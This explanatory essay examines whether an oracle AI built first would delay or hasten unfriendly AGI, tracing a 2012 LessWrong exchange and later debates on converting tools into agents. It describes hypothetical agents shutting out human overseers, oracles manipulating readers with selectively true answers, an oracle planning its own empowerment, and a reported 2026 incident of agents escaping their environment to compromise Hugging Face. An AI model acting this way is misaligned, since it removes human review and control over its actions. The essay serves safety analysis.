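# If Oracle AI Comes First: Would It Delay or Hasten Unfriendly AGI, and How Long Would the Window Last?

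## The question and the 2012 exchange that raised it

An oracle AI, or oracle, is an artificial intelligence of at least human level that affects the world only by answering questions. It is one of the older proposals for safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. Most writing on oracles is about the safety of the oracle itself, meaning whether its builders could keep it confined and trust its answers.

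A group might build a working oracle before anyone builds an AI that acts on its own and threatens human survival. The oracle might delay the dangerous system, because researchers could use it to study safety and governments would have proof that the matter is urgent. It might also hasten the dangerous system, because a group with an oracle already has most of the parts of an autonomous machine. Either way, some time would pass between the two, and the length of that interval would limit what anyone could do with it.

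In a March 2012 comment on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked Stuart Armstrong how long that interval would be. Armstrong gave no figure. The thread is short and informal, and nobody in it offers data, but it contains most of the considerations an answer would depend on.

### Oracles, agents and friendliness

Suppose the managers of a city's water utility want to cut its electricity bill by a third. If they ask an oracle, it gives them a document advising them to pump at night when power is cheap, replace certain worn valves, and lower the pressure in two districts. Their engineers read it, reject the advice on pressure because one of the districts has a hospital, and carry out the rest. An agent is an AI that pursues goals by taking actions on its own initiative. Given the same request, it connects to the pump controls and the purchasing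 account, changes the schedule, orders the valves, and keeps making adjustments for as long as it runs. If lower pressure near the hospital saves power, the agent lowers it unless its designers thought to rule that out. An engineer who overrides the pumps by hand pushes the bill back up, so keeping the engineer out would serve the goal. The oracle and the agent could do identical calculations, but with the oracle, people decide which results to apply to the pumps.

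Unfriendly AGI is an autonomous AI of at least human generality whose goals are incompatible with human survival or human control. It need not be hostile. The water agent's indifference to the hospital would be enough in an AI with much greater ability, acting at a much greater scale. Friendly AI is an autonomous AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity. Texts of the period shorten these terms to UFAI and FAI, and oracle AI to OAI. They also use "genie" for an AI that carries out commands in the world, whereas an oracle only replies.

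Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, first suggested the name "oracle" for such a system. He, Armstrong and Anders Sandberg published the standard treatment, *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), which defines an oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. *Oracle AI*, the entry in LessWrong's encyclopedia, is a little firmer, calling an oracle "probably" safer. The entry also reserves the name for superintelligent systems, while the paper's definition sets no level of ability. The wider definition is more useful for a question about timing, since the first oracle may be no more intelligent than its builders.

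Part of the danger comes from the definition's exception for answers. An answer affects the world because somebody reads it and acts on it. A system that understands its readers well could choose answers that influence what they do, so the 2012 paper discusses the psychological weaknesses of the people who would question an oracle as well as the locks on its hardware.

A deeper objection is that oracles are less distinct from agents than they appear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, a Californian non-profit that worked on friendly AI, raised it in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), where he treated the oracle as a suggestion that people occasionally make without thinking it through. As LessWrong summarises his argument, any hard question has many possible answers and very few right ones, so a system that reliably finds the right ones must contain some process that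 selects them. That process amounts to a goal of having correct beliefs. More computing power and resources would serve this goal, so a sufficiently capable oracle might find that it could answer a question better by turning all the matter around it, including people, into computing hardware.

The argument has a gap. A process can search among candidate answers without searching for actions that would improve its searching. A pocket calculator, for example, reliably finds correct answers with no tendency to acquire more circuits. Luke Muehlhauser, who then directed the Singularity Institute, made a similar distinction in a taxonomy of oracles based on a draft by Daniel Dewey. Some oracles would be goal-directed systems whose goal is to inform. Muehlhauser held that these could be safe only if their goals matched human values completely, and anyone able to achieve that could build a friendly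 AI instead. Other oracles would have no goals and would simply compute outputs from inputs, like a system that takes a body of data and returns probabilities for what comes next. The taxonomy lists hazards for these as well. A predictor might develop goal-seeking behaviour, and its predictions influence the people who read them. The size of the step from an oracle to an agent therefore depends a good deal on the type of oracle, which the participants in the 2012 thread did not specify.

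### Armstrong's proposal

The thread is in the comments on Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), the first post in a series on strategy. Muehlhauser assumed that humanity faces both a risk of extinction from AI and a chance at a very good future, and asked what to do about it. His list of some two dozen questions included how feasible an oracle would be, how hard friendly AI is to create, and which problems people must solve themselves and which they could leave to an AI. He also assumed, importantly for the thread, that people cannot try several intelligence explosions (runaway episodes of AI improving AI) and keep the one that works best, so they have to work out what to do beforehand.

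Armstrong, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, answered most items on the list in a line or two each. He thought friendly AI would probably be extraordinarily hard to build, and he called the feasibility of oracles "as yet unknown". He wanted a solid effort to find out whether oracles, or AIs built to have only a limited impact, could work. He thought that trying to stop other people from building dangerous AI would probably fail, and that giving a company useful advice on making its own systems safer was more likely to work.

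Armstrong had also recommended work on whole brain emulation, the copying of a particular human brain into software, and Dai asked how the two recommendations fitted together. Dai mainly wanted to know how a successful oracle would lead to a good outcome. Armstrong replied that he differed from the Singularity Institute mainly because he doubted that anyone could build friendly AI in time, so he preferred to explore several alternatives. He said researchers might use an oracle to help build a friendly AI, or the existence of an oracle might lead people to take AI seriously, which might in turn lead to friendly AI.

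Vladimir Nesov, another forum regular, questioned the reasoning behind this preference. Armstrong had said that the alternatives to friendly AI were less likely to work but more likely to be "implementable", and Nesov could not see why reaching a stated goal should count in a project's favour if the goal turns out to be no good. If *b* is the chance that a project completes its design and *s* is the chance that the completed design turns out well, the chance of a good result is *b* × *s*. With invented figures, a friendly AI project with *b* = 1% and *s* = 90% gives 0.9%, and an oracle project with *b* = 20% and *s* = 30% gives 6%. Armstrong's preference makes sense if, as in this example, the oracle project's higher *b* outweighs its lower *s*.

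The product leaves out the 14% of cases (20% × 70%, from the same figures) in which the oracle project finishes its oracle and things go badly. Whether those cases count against the project depends on what its builders would have done otherwise. The failures make little difference if the builders would have made an unfriendly AGI anyway, but if they would have built nothing, each failure is a disaster that the project caused.

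### Dai's objection and the question of the window

Dai's main objection was that it seemed "a short step from OAI to UFAI, but a long path to FAI". The path to FAI is long because its builders must still work out what it should value, and he found it hard to see how an oracle would help with ethics. Promoting oracles therefore seemed dangerous to him unless their builders worked in secret and could keep the secret. This conflicted with Armstrong's second route, which depends on the public knowing that the oracle exists.

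Armstrong replied with a narrower claim. He wanted to steer projects that were on course to produce unfriendly AGI towards oracles, so that the first AGIs would be oracles, but he did not advocate building oracles in general. This addresses the failures in the calculation above, provided that he could tell which projects would succeed anyway.

Dai then asked what good it would do for the first AGIs to be oracles if unfriendly ones followed immediately after. He argued that once the knowledge of how to build an oracle begins to spread, somebody will fail to contain theirs or will deliberately modify it into an AGI that acts on its own initiative. He linked to a "recent post" of his for background, but it is uncertain which post he meant. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists nothing between 18 November 2011 and 21 March 2012, and it leaves out many of Dai's comments, so he may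 have meant a comment.

The commenter cousin_it replied that people could already think productively about how to win if oracles came first, and pointed to posts by the researcher Paul Christiano on "formal instructions". Armstrong agreed. Dai read the posts as a possible way to build a friendly AI directly, with no bearing on oracles.

Armstrong then gave his fullest defence. He granted that a world in which everybody has an oracle would not work, because oracles are so dangerous without proper containment. But he argued that an oracle lets people experiment, whereas the friendly AI approach relies on getting the theory right without testing it. The experiments could include attempts at a friendly AI or an AI of limited impact, if people could find safe ways to run them. This partly answers Muehlhauser's premise about trial and error, since a group might rehearse some of the steps before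 an intelligence explosion, even though nobody can rehearse the explosion itself. Armstrong added that an oracle, unlike a genie, opens a window in which people know that superintelligence is possible and are still alive to act on that knowledge. He also saw no drawback in turning a project that would otherwise produce unfriendly AGI into an oracle project.

Dai conceded that he might be underestimating how long knowledge of oracles would take to spread, especially if the first oracle project were military. Armstrong had recommended that military development of AI take priority over commercial and academic development. But Dai noted that armed forces and their contractors did not seem to be better than others at network security. He asked how long Armstrong expected the window of opportunity to be, defining it as the time from the first successful oracle to the first unfriendly AGI, assuming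 that nobody builds a friendly AI in the meantime.

Armstrong replied that oracles help most if takeoff, the rise of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it, happens at a medium speed. He did not estimate the length of the window in months or years, and neither did anyone else in the exchange. Elsewhere under *AI Risk and Opportunity*, he recalled that his Oxford colleagues had put probabilities of between 20% and 80% on each link in the chain from "AI is possible this century" to catastrophe, and that the product was between 10% and 20%, though he could not find the original figures.

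### Whether to steer or to stop

Dai also questioned the value of the experiments. He wanted friendly AI researchers to first weigh benefits against risks and decide which experiments they needed, if any, and then build limited systems for those experiments alone. A general oracle that can answer almost anything seemed to him unnecessarily dangerous for this purpose. The objection is strong because if a narrow system can run the same test, the test is no reason to prefer an oracle. Armstrong did not reply to it. Whether it holds depends on whether the useful experiments require a system with general intelligence, which neither of them could know.

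Dai also disagreed that redirecting a project has no drawback, since the right course might be to persuade the project to build no AGI at all. Armstrong had already said that he expected such persuasion to fail. When Dai pressed the point, Armstrong answered that he was helping to organise a conference with AGI researchers and would know better afterwards how they reacted to these ideas. Their disagreement here is largely about a factual question, whether any developers would stop if asked. Steering developers towards oracles has a drawback only if some would, because a project that accepts the oracle as a compromise might otherwise have halted.

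Nesov also worried that once safety guidelines for oracles exist, it may become harder to argue against pushing AGI in general, because developers can point to the guidelines. He shared Dai's doubt that oracles would help much, so he thought the idea might do net harm and should be weighed more carefully. Armstrong replied that, in his experience, getting AGI researchers to admit that there might be safety issues at all was "over 90% of the battle". Nesov did not count that as progress by itself. He argued that a researcher who believes that there are safety issues, and that following the oracle guidelines deals with them, may be worse placed than one who has never considered them, because the problem now seems solved.

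Armstrong and Nesov were both guessing how AI researchers think. Armstrong had some evidence from talking with researchers, but those conversations could show only whether they admit a danger, and Nesov was concerned with what they do after admitting it.

### Conversion, diffusion and the use of the time

The exchange leaves three matters in dispute, and Dai's question can't be answered until they are at least roughly settled. One is the conversion of an oracle into an agent. Dai named two ways it could happen, failed containment and deliberate modification, and called the step short but didn't say what it involves. If he is right, the first group's own carelessness or ambition could end the window within days of opening it, whatever the rest of the world knows.

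Diffusion, the spread of the ability to build oracles from the first group to others, matters even if the first group is careful. As long as that group is alone, its discipline is enough to keep the window open. With ten groups, the window lasts only until the least disciplined one makes a mistake or decides it wants an agent. Dai conceded that he might be wrong about how fast diffusion would happen. Armstrong agreed that oracles should not be available to everyone but did not describe a way to prevent that.

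Finally, Armstrong and Dai disagreed about what people could do with the time. Armstrong counted on experiments and on a public that had seen the danger. Dai doubted that experiments on a general oracle would bring friendly AI nearer, and thought the effort might be better put into persuading developers not to build AGI. On Dai's view, even a window of many years could do little for safety, while Armstrong needed only enough time to run the experiments and act on the results.

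## What the window measures, and what delay and acceleration mean

Dai asked how much time would pass between the first oracle and the first unfriendly AGI. Whether the oracle delays or hastens unfriendly AGI is a separate question, because it also depends on when unfriendly AGI would have come without an oracle. It is easy to mistake a long interval after the oracle for a delay.

### Window and shift

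The window, W, is an interval within one history:

W = T(unfriendly AGI) − T(oracle)

The shift, S, is a difference between two histories:

S = T(unfriendly AGI, oracle first) − T(unfriendly AGI, no oracle)

A positive shift is a delay and a negative shift is an acceleration. Suppose, with invented dates, that unfriendly AGI would arrive in 2040 if nobody built an oracle. An oracle in 2034 followed by unfriendly AGI in 2037 gives a window of three years and an acceleration of three years. An oracle in 2039 followed by unfriendly AGI in 2042 gives the same window but a delay of two years. If the oracle came in 2030 and unfriendly AGI still arrived in 2042, the delay would still be two years, but the window would be twelve.

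The oracle's head start, H, is the time between its arrival and the date unfriendly AGI would have arrived without it. Then S = W − H, so an oracle causes a delay only if the window is longer than the head start. The oracle of 2034 has a head start of six years and a window of three, so S = −3. The oracle of 2039 has a head start of one year and the same window, so S = +2.

Armstrong's plan to redirect a project that was about to produce unfriendly AGI is a special case, which may be why the 2012 thread never separated the window from the delay. If that project would have finished in 2036, ahead of everyone else, and builds an oracle that year instead, then H is zero and every year of window is a year of delay. Dai replied that it might be better to persuade the project to build nothing, which changes the comparison. If the project would have agreed to stop, and the next one would not have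 finished until 2044, then an oracle in 2036 followed by unfriendly AGI in 2039 still gives a three-year window but brings unfriendly AGI forward by five years.

Survivors could measure the window afterwards, but no one could measure the shift, because that would mean comparing a history with the oracle to one without it, and only one of them happens. Every claim that an oracle would delay or hasten unfriendly AGI therefore rests on a guess about the other history.

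Current arguments about "delay" usually concern a different kind of delay, one caused by policy. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed putting off superintelligence until 2040, and the proposal's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo said in an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay would give society more time to prepare. A slowdown that set all AI research back by five years would move the dates in the example from 2034, 2037 and 2040 to 2039, 2042 and 2045. Everyone would gain five years, but the window would still be three years long and the oracle would still bring unfriendly AGI forward by three years.

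### What counts as the first oracle

Choosing a later opening date shortens the window by the same amount but doesn't change when unfriendly AGI arrives. The choice affects the delay or acceleration only by determining which systems the scenario without an oracle excludes.

"Oracle" describes how people run a system more than how they build it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that people can turn essentially any AGI into an oracle by constraining its interaction with the real world. So the window opens when a capable enough system exists and its builders keep it to answering questions. It may last only a few hours if they lift the restriction the same day.

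Dai counted from the first success, not from its announcement, so his window includes any time the oracle is kept secret. Suppose the builders succeed in 2034 and reveal the oracle in 2036, and unfriendly AGI follows in 2037. Armstrong hoped for both experiments and public alarm. In this case, the builders would have three years for experiments, but everyone else would have one year to react.

Recent mathematical results show how far apart such dates can be. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began training an internal model on 28 August. On 5 September, agents running on it resolved a roughly 90-year-old question about the equations of fluid motion, and OpenAI announced the result on 8 September. On 26 October it announced a result about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic forces. Mint's *AI has proved that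 a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists said it was satisfied on 10 November, when outsiders had still not seen the 1,147-page proof. Whether or not these systems count as oracles, a historian would have to choose between the dates of the result, the announcement, the outside check and the public release.

It is better not to count a system that is superhuman only in mathematics as the oracle that opens the window. Sarma and Hay, in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), allow for oracles of limited ability and study mathematical software as an example. But if ordinary computer algebra counted, the window would have opened decades ago, and we could learn little about danger from its length. Removing the restrictions on such a system would not produce an AGI, because it lacks general ability, and it could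 not advise on most of what a friendly AI would need. It could still speed up AI research and so bring unfriendly AGI nearer before any window had opened.

Mathematics is also a misleading test of whether an oracle is "successful", because a program can check a proof line by line. Even there, Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the computer-checked version of the Navier–Stokes proof does not match the written paper, although the Hindustan Times, in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, reports that Hansen thinks the checked version does contain a solution. No such program exists for advice on economics or on the design of a friendly AI, so readers might need years to find out whether the oracle had worked.

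An oracle could also be accurate and manipulative. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes a game in which a player takes advice from a program that plays far better than either side but may be trying to make the player lose. A hostile adviser is likely enough that the player would do better to always ignore the advice than to always follow it. A hostile chess adviser has to recommend bad moves, but an oracle that answers a wider range of questions could do harm using only true statements, by selecting which ones to give. The window opens with such a system if "successful" means accurate, but if it means that people can safely use the answers, the window opens later or not at all. If the manipulation works so well that readers do whatever the system steers them towards, human control is over and the window has closed, even though nobody has built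 an agent in the usual sense.

A chatbot that can call on other software is harder to classify as an oracle or an agent. In a 2019 LessWrong post that he has since said does not reflect his current thinking, Steve Byrnes distinguished agents by actions other than answering questions, writing that an agent "might also send emails, control actuators, etc." By that test, a chatbot with an email account is an agent, but the Navier–Stokes system remains hard to classify. People posed a problem and got back a proof, but the group that found it had about 10,000 agents running at once. They ran code, consulted a cached copy of the internet, and sent 2.7 million messages. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls them autonomous agents, which is a fair description of how the system worked internally.

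For measuring the window, the system's effect on the outside world matters more. A workable test is whether the system can change anything beyond its own computers before a person has read its answer. A system that reads a cached copy of the internet passes, because reading the copy doesn't alter any live website, but one with a browser that can fill in forms fails. The test is reliable only if the system is well isolated. Under a stricter test that ruled out all tools, developers might never build an oracle, and the window would then have no opening date.

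### What counts as the first unfriendly AGI

Changing what counts as the end of the window directly changes its length. It also changes the shift, because the new standard applies to the history without an oracle too.

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). An autonomous system that does harm but cannot take over is not an unfriendly AGI in the sense used here, since people can still stop it and change course. Such events belong inside the window, because ending it at one of them would exclude the period when people had most reason to act.

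In an essay that Axios describes in the same article, OpenAI's Dean Ball imagines "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. They might go on for years without obeying anyone or conquering anything. These agents close the window if losing control means that nobody can shut them down. If it means that people can no longer decide their own future, the window stays open for as long as people could still contain the agents or prevent something worse.

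Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* proposes a different end for the window, the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He expects this loss is more likely to be gradual than to happen in a single day, and thinks it might come years before the system that finally does the damage. In one of his scenarios, a company that dismisses the danger uses AI tools, none of them agents, to win the argument about safety. In another, persuasion tools damage public reasoning so badly that the problem becomes far harder to solve. Oracles would be capable enough to bring about either scenario. He also doubts that an economic boom would give warning. He notes that European powers controlled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, well before world growth accelerated around 1850, though he cautions against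 relying heavily on such parallels.

The choice of end can even reverse the sign of the shift. In the invented history below, the oracle arrives in 2034.

| Event taken as the end | Date, oracle first | Date, no oracle | Window | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An autonomous system does serious harm, and people stop it | 2035 | 2037 | 1 year | 2 years earlier |
| People lose most of their ability to reduce the risk | 2039 | 2038 | 5 years | 1 year later |
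| An unfriendly AGI exists | 2042 | 2040 | 8 years | 2 years later |

This could happen if the oracle gave careless people capable systems sooner and the early accidents then frightened governments into holding back the rest. Someone who looked only at accidents would conclude that the oracle had hastened the danger. Dai ends the window at the arrival of an unfriendly AGI, which is easier to define than a gradual loss of influence, but the last three years of that eight-year window would be nearly useless.

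### Lead, takeoff and the time before AGI

A developer's lead is the time until its closest rival can do the same thing. The window can be shorter than the lead if the first group turns its own oracle into an agent, or longer if the rivals are also careful. A developer can also use up its lead, which *Slowing AI*, a series of forum posts, calls "burning" it. A laboratory that is two years ahead can stop for a year and remain in front, but it can't use that year again. A temporary ban on the largest training runs would let weaker laboratories catch up, whereas a rise in the cost of computing would slow all laboratories by roughly the same amount. If the danger came from the first group, a ban could halve its lead without changing the window.

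Takeoff measures growth in ability, though a report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, explains that the term has competing definitions. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* counts from human-level AI to superintelligence, while the report focuses mainly on the earlier climb to human-level AI from AI that is less capable but already has a huge impact. Neither interval has to match the window. An oracle might become vastly superhuman within a month and stay confined for three years. Or takeoff might take a decade, and somebody might turn a human-level oracle into an unfriendly agent in its first week. Armstrong's remark about medium-speed takeoff therefore doesn't imply any particular length for the window.

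The time left before AGI runs from today, and most of it may pass before the window opens. Its length can still be a clue to what comes later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* forecasts a slower takeoff if AI research becomes fully automated only towards 2045 than if that happens soon. This is a correlation between two forecasts, so a late oracle could still have a short window.

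### Why the window is a deadline

Dai's window is conditional on nobody building a friendly AI in the meantime. Without that condition, the window might never close, because a friendly AI powerful enough to stop others from building an unfriendly one would keep it open indefinitely. An average over all futures would mix those successes with the failures. With the condition, the window measures only the time available before failure, much as a doctor might estimate how long a patient would live without treatment. A friendly AI that would take F years to build after the first oracle arrives in time only if F is less than W. A forecast of a four-year window therefore means that unfriendly AGI would arrive four years after the oracle if nobody built a friendly AI first.

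Extra years help only if somebody uses them. *Slowing AI* lists several uses, including research on safety and policy, action by governments, and covering the extra cost of making a particular system safe, which its author calls the "alignment tax". The series also argues that, roughly speaking, time is more valuable near the end, when researchers have stronger models and can see better what the dangerous systems will look like. If so, an acceleration can be worth accepting. In the example with the oracle of 2034, researchers exchange six ordinary years for three years with an oracle, and they lose nothing if the oracle at least doubles their rate of progress. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes a similar point among the reasons people give against slowing down, the claim that safety work done far in advance is nearly useless, so an early delay gains little.

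Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds this uneven value of time into a model of when to launch AGI. He separates the wait until AGI is ready from a deliberate pause before its release. He assumes, without having measured it, that the pause brings a "safety windfall" because researchers can finally test the real system: progress is very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about a year, close to the old rate for several years, and very slow after that. The decision-maker in his model weighs those gains against the deaths from ordinary causes that a safe superintelligence might prevent, and the best pause is often months or a few years long.

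The windfall would only partly carry over to an oracle. Bostrom's researchers have the system they are going to release, whereas researchers would learn less from testing an oracle if the later agents work differently. Bostrom's researchers can also choose when the pause ends, which nobody in Dai's window can do. If the windfall is real, though, lengthening a window from one month to twelve would do far more good than lengthening it from ten years to eleven. However, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof notes that lingering near a dangerous capability gives thieves more time to steal a model, and could do net harm if nobody uses the time to prepare.

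## How an oracle could be turned into an agent

Dai called the step from an oracle to an unfriendly AGI short, but he never set out why. The argument behind the word makes four claims:

- An oracle already has the knowledge and planning ability that an agent needs.
- Adding the ability to act is cheap.
- Somebody will want to add it.
- One conversion is enough to close the window.

If all four are true, the window stays open only as long as the oracle's owners can control everyone who uses it, including themselves. People have disputed each of the four, but most of the objections are about how long conversion would take or how dangerous the result would be, not whether it will happen.

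### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Two months after Dai's exchange with Armstrong, Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. One of his objections in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* was that the institute had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent" (Karnofsky, 2012).

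Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that tricking the user into taking it would serve. Karnofsky said that a tool and an agent differ in their instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. The tool then shows the user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives, whereas the agent carries the action out.

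Karnofsky distinguished his tool from an oracle, which he took to mean an agent in a box with wishes that its keepers must hold in check. He thought a tool would have no wishes at all. But a tool of human-level ability would still be an oracle in the sense that matters for the window. He expected AGI to be a tool by default, because nearly all existing software either runs as a tool or easily could. Even Watson, the IBM program that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could run as a tool by listing its best answers with a score beside each.

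Karnofsky offered this as reassurance, because programmers who can separate the calculation from the execution can leave the execution out. But the separation also makes conversion easy, since anyone who can edit the program can add it back. His argument that tools are safe is therefore also a good argument for Dai's view that turning a tool into an agent is a small step.

Some people had raised a version of this objection with him, saying that developers would choose agents in order to gain power quickly and outrun other teams. He answered that a programmer that reckless would also ignore any theory of friendliness, so the proper remedy was security to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair criticism of the Singularity Institute's research, but security would lengthen the window only if it worked.

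Karnofsky also described a much slower conversion, apparently without regarding it as one. Critics had worried that a tool would have to act in order to gather data. He replied that the tool could explain what data it lacked and how to collect them, and that people could later give it more freedom by dropping particular steps of human review once they had seen those steps work. In a comment under Yudkowsky's reply, he proposed something similar for powerful planning programs. The program would print its plan and answer questions about it, and people would adjust the program until the plan looked safe, then carry out the plan by other means. After enough successes, they might automate more of the process. Each relaxation would be cautious, but after enough of them the tool would act without asking for approval. This might take years.

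Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) argued that tools and agents would differ less in how they work than in how they behave. A planner that outperforms people must understand what its user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find good plans without examining every possible one, and explain the result. An agent needs all of this except perhaps the explanation. Yudkowsky's example of a hard planning problem was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. An oracle that improved on human solutions to such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs.

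He also doubted that showing the plan to a person first would protect anyone very much. If an oracle recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as the oracle predicts. They must then take the answer on faith or do without it. But he admitted that he had made little progress in specifying what is gained when a human approves an AI's suggestion. The forum post *Tools versus agents* gives a simple example in which approval helps. An AI asked to prevent human suffering comes up with two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. Any reader would reject the first, while an agent might carry it out. Human review therefore protects against plans whose faults are visible, and turning the oracle into an agent removes that protection.

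Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether tool AI is safe, but both support part of the argument that turning an oracle into an agent is a short step. Yudkowsky gives reasons to think that a capable oracle already contains most of an agent, and Karnofsky gives reasons to think that the missing part is small.

### What answering questions does not teach

Planning an action and carrying it out are different skills. When the oracle advises the water utility to replace certain valves, the engineers deal with problems such as a supplier sending the wrong size or a bolt that has rusted in place. They may not mention these problems afterwards. An agent has to notice and recover from each problem itself, or the rest of its plan fails.

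Small error rates matter much more as a result. A system that gets each step right with probability *p* and never recovers from a mistake finishes an *n*-step task with probability *p*ⁿ. At 98% per step, which would be very good for advice, it finishes a 50-step task only 36% of the time. A system that catches and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes has an effective rate of 99.8% per step and finishes the same task 90% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show how an oracle could know nearly everything an agent needs and still make a poor agent.

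*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, makes the best-known case that acting improves a system's intelligence as well as its usefulness. One of its examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then reached superhuman level by playing against itself, partly because it could explore positions that never appeared in the human games. Gwern also imagines a robot arm learning to grip from a record of random movements. A successful grip needs a long and precise sequence of movements, so the record would probably contain no successful grips to learn from. An arm that can act makes progress by trying its best guess, seeing what happens and trying again.

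People usually cite Gwern's essay to support the view that turning an oracle into an agent is a short step, since it gives owners another reason to want agents. But it also weakens the claim that an oracle already has what an agent needs. If systems learn important things only by acting, an oracle that has never acted has not learned them, and its owner would have to give it practice after the conversion. If Gwern is right, owners are more likely to convert an oracle, but the conversion will take longer.

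An oracle could do much of what he counts as action. His examples include a neural network choosing which part of an image to examine, how long to compute, or which examples to train on next, none of which changes anything outside the system's own computers. AlphaGo's games against itself were also internal. An oracle could practise programming or mathematics in the same way without leaving confinement, and the practice would make it more like an agent. Acting in the world gives the largest advantage where no good simulation exists, as in negotiation or laboratory work.

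Gwern gives what he calls a trivial proof that agents can't do worse than tools. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, so it can match any tool, and it does better wherever action helps. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act, and he grants that agents are harder to build and may need far more computation to train. In the first months after an oracle appears, an agent made from it could easily be worse than the original.

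Gwern notes, however, that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, could imitate agents convincingly although it was trained only to predict text. People write a great deal about trying to get things done, and a system that learns to predict their writing well also learns some of how they do it. An oracle trained on human text would therefore probably start with a rough ability to act. Someone trying to turn an oracle into an agent might have less to start from if its design left out goals from the beginning, as in the one proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

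### Why owners would let an oracle act

People use answers to get something else. As Gwern puts it, people want good advice about a route only because they want to reach their destination. An oracle leaves the work of acting on its answers to people, who are slow and expensive.

Human review also slows decisions by a larger proportion as the oracle improves. Suppose an oracle takes nine hours to prepare a decision and a person takes one hour to check it. Removing the check saves a tenth of the time. If a better oracle prepares the decision in 54 minutes, the check takes more than half of the total time, and removing it more than doubles the speed. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Gwern applies it to high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell shares in fractions of a second.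 If human oversight takes half the time of each decision, no improvement to the program can make the whole process more than twice as fast.

Human review may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players did well by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so human judgement probably stays useful for longer in areas where people still disagree about what counts as a good result.

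Kaj Sotala, a Finnish researcher who has written widely on AI risk, considered why a group that had successfully confined an AI might release it on purpose. Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, gives four reasons:

- The owner wants to make money or fears losing to competitors. Sotala expects established companies to hold back, since they have a lot to lose if the system malfunctions, but thinks start-ups have an incentive to take the risk.
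- The owner thinks that confinement is wrong, perhaps because the AI may have moral rights or has come to seem like a child.
- The owner believes the AI is safe, either because it seems too weak to do harm or because its goals seem to match human values.
- The owner is desperate. Somebody who is dying or losing a war might prefer a small chance that the AI saves them to near-certain death.

Competition would affect the most owners and has the most evidence behind it. Sotala cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 through a software fault, as a sign that companies will trust autonomous programs with enough money to ruin them. But owners' confidence in the AI's safety may matter more for the length of the window, because it grows with time. An oracle that has given good answers for three years looks safer than one that started last week, even if its record shows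 little about how it would behave when free to act. Only one unlucky owner would have to become desperate, and desperation would be worst in a war, when outsiders would have little influence over what the owner did.

In an earlier survey, Sotala and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy applied this reasoning directly to oracles. They expected financial markets to adopt most advances towards AGI quickly, with little opportunity for a person to vet each decision, and saw similar pressure in warfare and other contests that reward speed. They concluded that oracles would be unlikely to remain pure oracles for long. They did not estimate how long, and their evidence came from narrow systems.

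An oracle might advise its owner to turn it into an agent. Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) considers the best plan for almost any goal, given the money, energy and other resources that the oracle's owner controls. The oracle is one of those resources and may be the most valuable, so for many goals the best plan would put the oracle in charge of carrying it out. This might not be obvious from the plan, which could be a complicated scheme that puts the oracle in charge as a side effect. The argument requires only a thorough search for good plans and an owner who follows the advice, so despite the paper's title, the oracle doesn't have to want anything.

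A commenter objected that a tool told to do one finite thing and then stop would do so. Armstrong answered that the tool could suggest a plan for turning it into an agent and then stop. He agreed that his argument described a toy case and that nobody yet knew how far it applied to real systems. An owner could also tell the oracle to leave itself out of its plans. That would deal with the obvious cases, but the owner would probably miss some indirect ones.

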